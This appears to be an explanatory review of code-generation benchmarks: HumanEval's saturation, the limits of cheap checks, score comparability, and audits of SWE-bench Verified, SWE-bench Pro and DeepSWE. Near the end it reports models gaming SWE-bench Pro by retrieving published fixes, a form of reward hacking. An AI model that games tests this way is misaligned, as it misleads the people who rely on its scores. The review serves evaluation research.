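Hardware description languages such as Verilog describe circuits. A simulator can feed signals into a design step by step and compare the outputs with those of a correct design. This is close to a unit test, except that the order and timing of the signals matter. A design that passes in simulation may still be too slow or too large to manufacture, and checking this requires further tools.

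### What the cheaper checks save and what they miss

For CloudEval-YAML, comparing every answer with its reference took 21.9 seconds, while running the tests took more than ten hours on one machine and just under half an hour on 64. The machine time cost only $0.71 to $5.51, but writing the dataset took more than 1,200 hours of human work.

Terraform configurations are more expensive to test by deployment because they create real cloud resources. Kon and colleagues avoided deployment because even a simple configuration can take minutes or hours to set up, and because a successful deployment doesn't prove that the user got what they asked for. Nekrasov and colleagues replaced AWS with an emulator that imitates its services on a local machine. This removes the risk of creating paid resources by accident, but an emulator can only reveal faults in the behaviour it imitates.

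Xu and colleagues tried to avoid running tests by training a classifier to predict the results from scores that take little compute. The classifier put most of 12 models in the right order, but its estimates of their test scores were typically off by 5 to 30% and in the worst case by 80%. Kon and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the Terraform answers instead, and 70 to 90% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A current model would probably judge better, but it would need checking against real tests first.

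The share of failures that a quick check misses also depends on the model. In Jouini's results, schema validation caught 90% of Qwen's failures, 70% of GPT-4o's and 40% of GPT-5.4's. Weak models mostly invent settings that don't exist, which a schema check finds in seconds. Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, so a larger share of their failures are in files that pass the check.

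## What a high score predicts, and how the benchmarks are used after saturation

Developers' self-reported HumanEval scores rose from 28.8% in 2021 to 99.3% in 2025. The table lists some of these scores. Those from November 2023 onwards come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public list of benchmark results that includes the code for running the tests.

| Release | Model | Score (%) | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
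| July 2021 | Codex | 28.8 | Base model continues the signature and docstring |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0 | Base model, no solved examples in the prompt |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo preview | 83.7 | Chat model with a one-line general instruction |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 91.0 | The same |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0 | Reported score, prompt unknown |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, high setting | 97.6 | Model reasons at length before answering |
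| April 2025 | o4-mini, high setting | 99.3 | The same |

The rows don't form a single series, because the set-up changed along with the models. Choosing among several samples can also raise a score, as it did for Codex-S in 2021. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 48.1% for GPT-3.5 alone and 65.8% for GPT-3.5 with CodeT, which has the model write tests and use them to choose among its answers. GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than GPT-3.5 alone, but solved only two more problems than GPT-3.5 with CodeT.

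Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 with a HumanEval score of 74.4%. This was 7 points above the 67.0% reported for GPT-4's base model, but 9 points below the 83.7% that OpenAI lists for the chat version released a month before Gemini. Liu and colleagues had measured 88.4% for GPT-4 that same year. Scores for models called GPT-4 differ by up to 21 points, and the published figures don't separate the effects of further training, the prompt and the decoding method.

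The order at the top of OpenAI's list is also odd. GPT-4.5-preview scored 88.6%, behind the small GPT-4.1-mini at 93.8%. The large reasoning model o3 scored 88.4% at its high setting, 9 points below the smaller and older o3-mini, although o3 did better on graduate-level science questions. A 9-point gap is too big to be chance. With less reasoning, at its low setting, o3 still scored 87.3%, so the problems were probably not too hard for it. The form of its answers or the way the harness parsed them seems a likelier cause, but OpenAI gives no explanation.

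OpenAI stopped adding models to the list in July 2025. It said it would keep hosting the code for three tests, but HumanEval is not one of them. HumanEval was still downloaded 82,000 times from Hugging Face in July 2025. The number of users may be lower, because an automated test run may download a new copy each time, but the benchmark was clearly still widely used.

### Predicting results on other problems

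Across a wide range of models, HumanEval scores predict results on similar problems quite well. They had a correlation of 0.95 with the rankings on Matton and colleagues' newer problems, and HumanEval+ scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on Jain and colleagues' easy contest problems. Both comparisons use short, self-contained problems, so neither shows how well the scores predict performance in a large project.

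A correlation also doesn't show how much better one model will be than another. OpenAI tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from LeetCode. GPT-4 did better at every level of difficulty, as its HumanEval score would suggest, but the size of the gain varied enormously:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% | 19 |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 | 46 |
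| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 | 16 |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 | 7 |

Both models ranked below the 5th percentile of human contestants on Codeforces, a programming contest site. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used the base version of GPT-4 for HumanEval and the chat version for the contests. Still, no one could have predicted just from GPT-4 solving two thirds of HumanEval that it would solve three quarters of the easy LeetCode problems and a fifteenth of the hard ones.

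### Why the correlation fails for the leading models

In Matton and colleagues' study, the models ranked first, second and third on HumanEval came fifth, second and first on the new problems. The correlation of 0.95 comes mostly from the large differences between weak and strong models, and would hardly change if the top three swapped places.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the true scores of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score has an independent random error of 3 points. The correlation between measured and true scores is:

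√(20² / (20² + 3²)) = 0.99

Suppose the true scores of leading models have a standard deviation of 1 point. Near 95%, the random error on HumanEval that matters for comparing models is about 1.2 points. The correlation between measured and true scores then falls to √(1² / (1² + 1.2²)) = 0.64, and less than half of the variation in measured scores reflects real differences. This calculation excludes leaked problems and faulty tests, which can easily move a score by more than a point.

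More samples or more problems of the same kind would reduce the random error, but leading models would still differ mostly in skills HumanEval doesn't test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, for example, had almost the same HumanEval+ score but were 60 points apart on DeepSWE's repository tasks. Even with exact HumanEval+ scores, a buyer couldn't tell which of the two to use on a large project.

### Programmers working with the models

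*The RealHumanEval* (2024) tested whether programmers get more done with models that score higher on benchmarks. In the experiment, 243 programmers worked in a web interface with seven models of differing strength, through either autocomplete suggestions or chat. The productivity measures included time spent coding.

Programmers were more productive with models that scored higher on benchmarks, in both autocomplete and chat, but the gains in productivity were not proportional to the gains in score. This is plausible because a function with one wrong character gets no credit on a benchmark, while a programmer can correct it in seconds. Programmers also spend time reading suggestions, including correct ones, and benchmarks don't measure that time.

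Programmers did not reliably perform better with the models they preferred. Asking users which model they like is therefore a poor substitute for a benchmark, at least for predicting productivity.

The study is the best evidence that benchmark scores are related to something people care about, but it dates from 2024. With 243 programmers and seven models, it averaged about 35 programmers per model, enough to detect large differences but not small ones. It can't show whether a programmer today would notice the difference between a model that scores 95% and one that scores 99%.

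### Comparing base models and predicting their scores

HumanEval suits base models because they are trained to continue text such as a half-written function. Most repository tasks require a model to follow instructions and use tools, so developers can't easily run them until later in training. Comparing HumanEval scores is reasonable for two versions of a model trained on the same carefully filtered data, but much less so for models from different companies, since one recent base model could reproduce 96% of the problems and their solutions from memory.

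OpenAI also used HumanEval to predict GPT-4's ability before its training was complete. The prediction used smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI took the logarithm of each model's pass rate on each problem and fitted this formula, where C is the computing power used in training and α and k are positive constants:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

The logarithm makes early progress visible. A rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, though it barely changes an ordinary average. Suppose a small model has an average negative log pass rate of 2.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of e⁻², or 14%. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts that average by a fifth, a model with a thousand times as much computing power would have an average of 1.02 and a typical pass rate of 36%.

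OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The method needs problems that even small models solve occasionally, and a simple set like HumanEval has many of them. The method stops being useful once pass rates approach 100%, because their logarithm approaches zero and there is little left to predict.

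### Checking small and compressed models

Small models often still score well below the maximum on HumanEval, so the benchmark can separate good ones from bad ones. Leaked test problems may inflate scores, and this problem may be worse for small models because developers train many of them on synthetic exercises that resemble the test.

Developers also compress models, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, and need to check whether the smaller version still works. HumanEval is better suited to this check because both versions had the same training data, so any leaked problems raise both scores. The comparison can still mislead if compression damages memorised answers and general skill to different degrees.

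The bigger limit is the small number of problems. Suppose compression makes a model fail five problems it used to solve and solve two it used to fail. Its score drops by 1.8 points, but if compression had no real effect, seven changed answers would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time. A developer who wants to detect a loss of 1 or 2 points needs more problems, or at least many samples per problem.

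### Catching regressions

The best remaining use of a saturated benchmark is probably to check for regressions, which are losses of ability after a change to a model or its software. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues describe this kind of smoke test. It compares a model's score with its own previous score, so it doesn't matter much that other models also score 95%.

A saturated benchmark also works as a check on the harness. If a strong model suddenly scores 70%, the first step is to check whether the harness is cutting off answers or reading the wrong part of them. Someone outside OpenAI who got 88.4% for o3 would have had good reason to look at the failed answers before concluding anything about the model.

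A fall in a model's HumanEval score after an update is stronger evidence that the model got worse than a steady score is that it didn't. An update could make a model worse at using libraries, finding files or avoiding security flaws without changing any of the 164 short functions it writes for the benchmark.

### Testing research methods

Researchers often use HumanEval to test a new way of prompting or training, because it takes little compute and lets them compare results with earlier papers. For strong models this is now a bad choice. Kadam found that HumanEval+ scores fell after revision, but scores on newer contest problems did not. HumanEval+ scores also fell with almost every other technique on the two models that had started highest.

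A high starting score can make a useful method look harmful. Suppose a revision step repairs one in five wrong answers and breaks one in twenty right ones, for any model. A model that starts with 158 correct answers out of 164 gains about one and loses about eight, so its score falls by 4 points. A model that starts with 66 correct gains about twenty and loses about three, so its score rises by 10 points.

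HumanEval can still give a quick first indication for a small model that solves half the problems. Kadam found that weaker models gained more from the techniques in absolute terms, and warns that results from GPT-3.5 in 2023 are a poor guide to how a current reasoning model will perform. A method that helps a weak model on HumanEval therefore needs a second test with a strong model on newer problems.

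### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known successor, SWE-bench, uses real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to change the code to resolve it. Some of the hidden tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, and others check that nothing else has broken.

SWE-bench's early tasks had many faults, so OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of them. Three people checked each task, and in August 2024 OpenAI released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified.

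On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised others to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which the earlier checks had not prevented. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description doesn't give, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features the description never mentions.

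A claim on a job site that OpenAI called for HumanEval's retirement in February 2026 seems to come from this announcement, which concerns SWE-bench Verified and doesn't mention HumanEval.

OpenAI also looked for leaks by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes. Gemini reproduced the details of one fix from little more than the task's identifier. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't report what share of the tasks were in each model's training data, so the size of the leak is unknown.

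The best score was 80.9% at the time of the announcement. By 1 September 2026 it had reached 97.00%, according to Kadam. That score is hard to reconcile with the audit. If 59.4% of 138 tasks are faulty, that is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, that OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. A system that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have remembered or looked up the fixes, or guessed what the tests required from the project's conventions. In any of these cases, 97% is a poor measure of how well the system fixes unfamiliar bugs. The reviewers may also have been too strict, or someone may have repaired some tasks since.

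SWE-bench Verified scores also depend on the set-up, as HumanEval scores do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", reports that scores rose significantly after Epoch AI improved the software through which models edit and run code. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for one Claude model and all 500 for later ones.

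### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI designed it with longer tasks, some of them from private company code. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, the top models at launch scored about 23% on the public tasks, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues take that gap as strong evidence that models had memorised the older benchmark. But the new tasks were also meant to be harder, so memorisation and difficulty are both possible causes, as they are when scores fall from HumanEval to a harder set of functions.

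The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers found 249. OpenAI published the report on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than five months after making it.

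Auditors disagree about which fault is most common. OpenAI's reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reviewed 100 random tasks, found this to be the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The two audits chose their tasks differently. OpenAI began with an automatic filter based partly on failed attempts, which may have missed some tasks with lenient tests because such tests produce few failures.

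VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a third audit, by Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve compared an AI judge's verdicts with the test results on 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. According to the judge, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted a wrong solution 8.5% of the time and rejected a correct one 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an obvious interest in the result, but OpenAI's audit also found many tests that reject correct work.

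Models can also raise their scores by retrieving published fixes. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, and that its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% under stricter conditions. The score fell by much less than the share of retrieved answers, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without the fix.

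### Benchmarks written from scratch

DeepSWE avoids several of these faults by design. Its tasks are new, and, as Epoch AI explains, nobody has added their solutions to the public projects involved. The tests check what the program does instead of how the code is written, and the agents have no internet access. Models also still have room to improve on it, since Claude Opus 5.5 fails about a quarter of the tasks.

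But DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, fewer than HumanEval. With one attempt per task, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, which comes from both the choice of tasks and the variation between attempts. DeepSWE's leaderboard averages four attempts per task, which reduces only the second part of this error. The protection against leaks may also weaken as the tasks and solutions circulate.

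Even accurate tests may not predict whether people would want the code. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which presents a competing benchmark, cites experiments by the evaluator METR in which models that scored high on SWE-bench tasks often wrote changes that the projects' maintainers would not have accepted. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now uses a version of FrontierCode as one of three equally weighted parts of its coding index. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the other two cover command-line work and questions about a repository. The index includes neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro.
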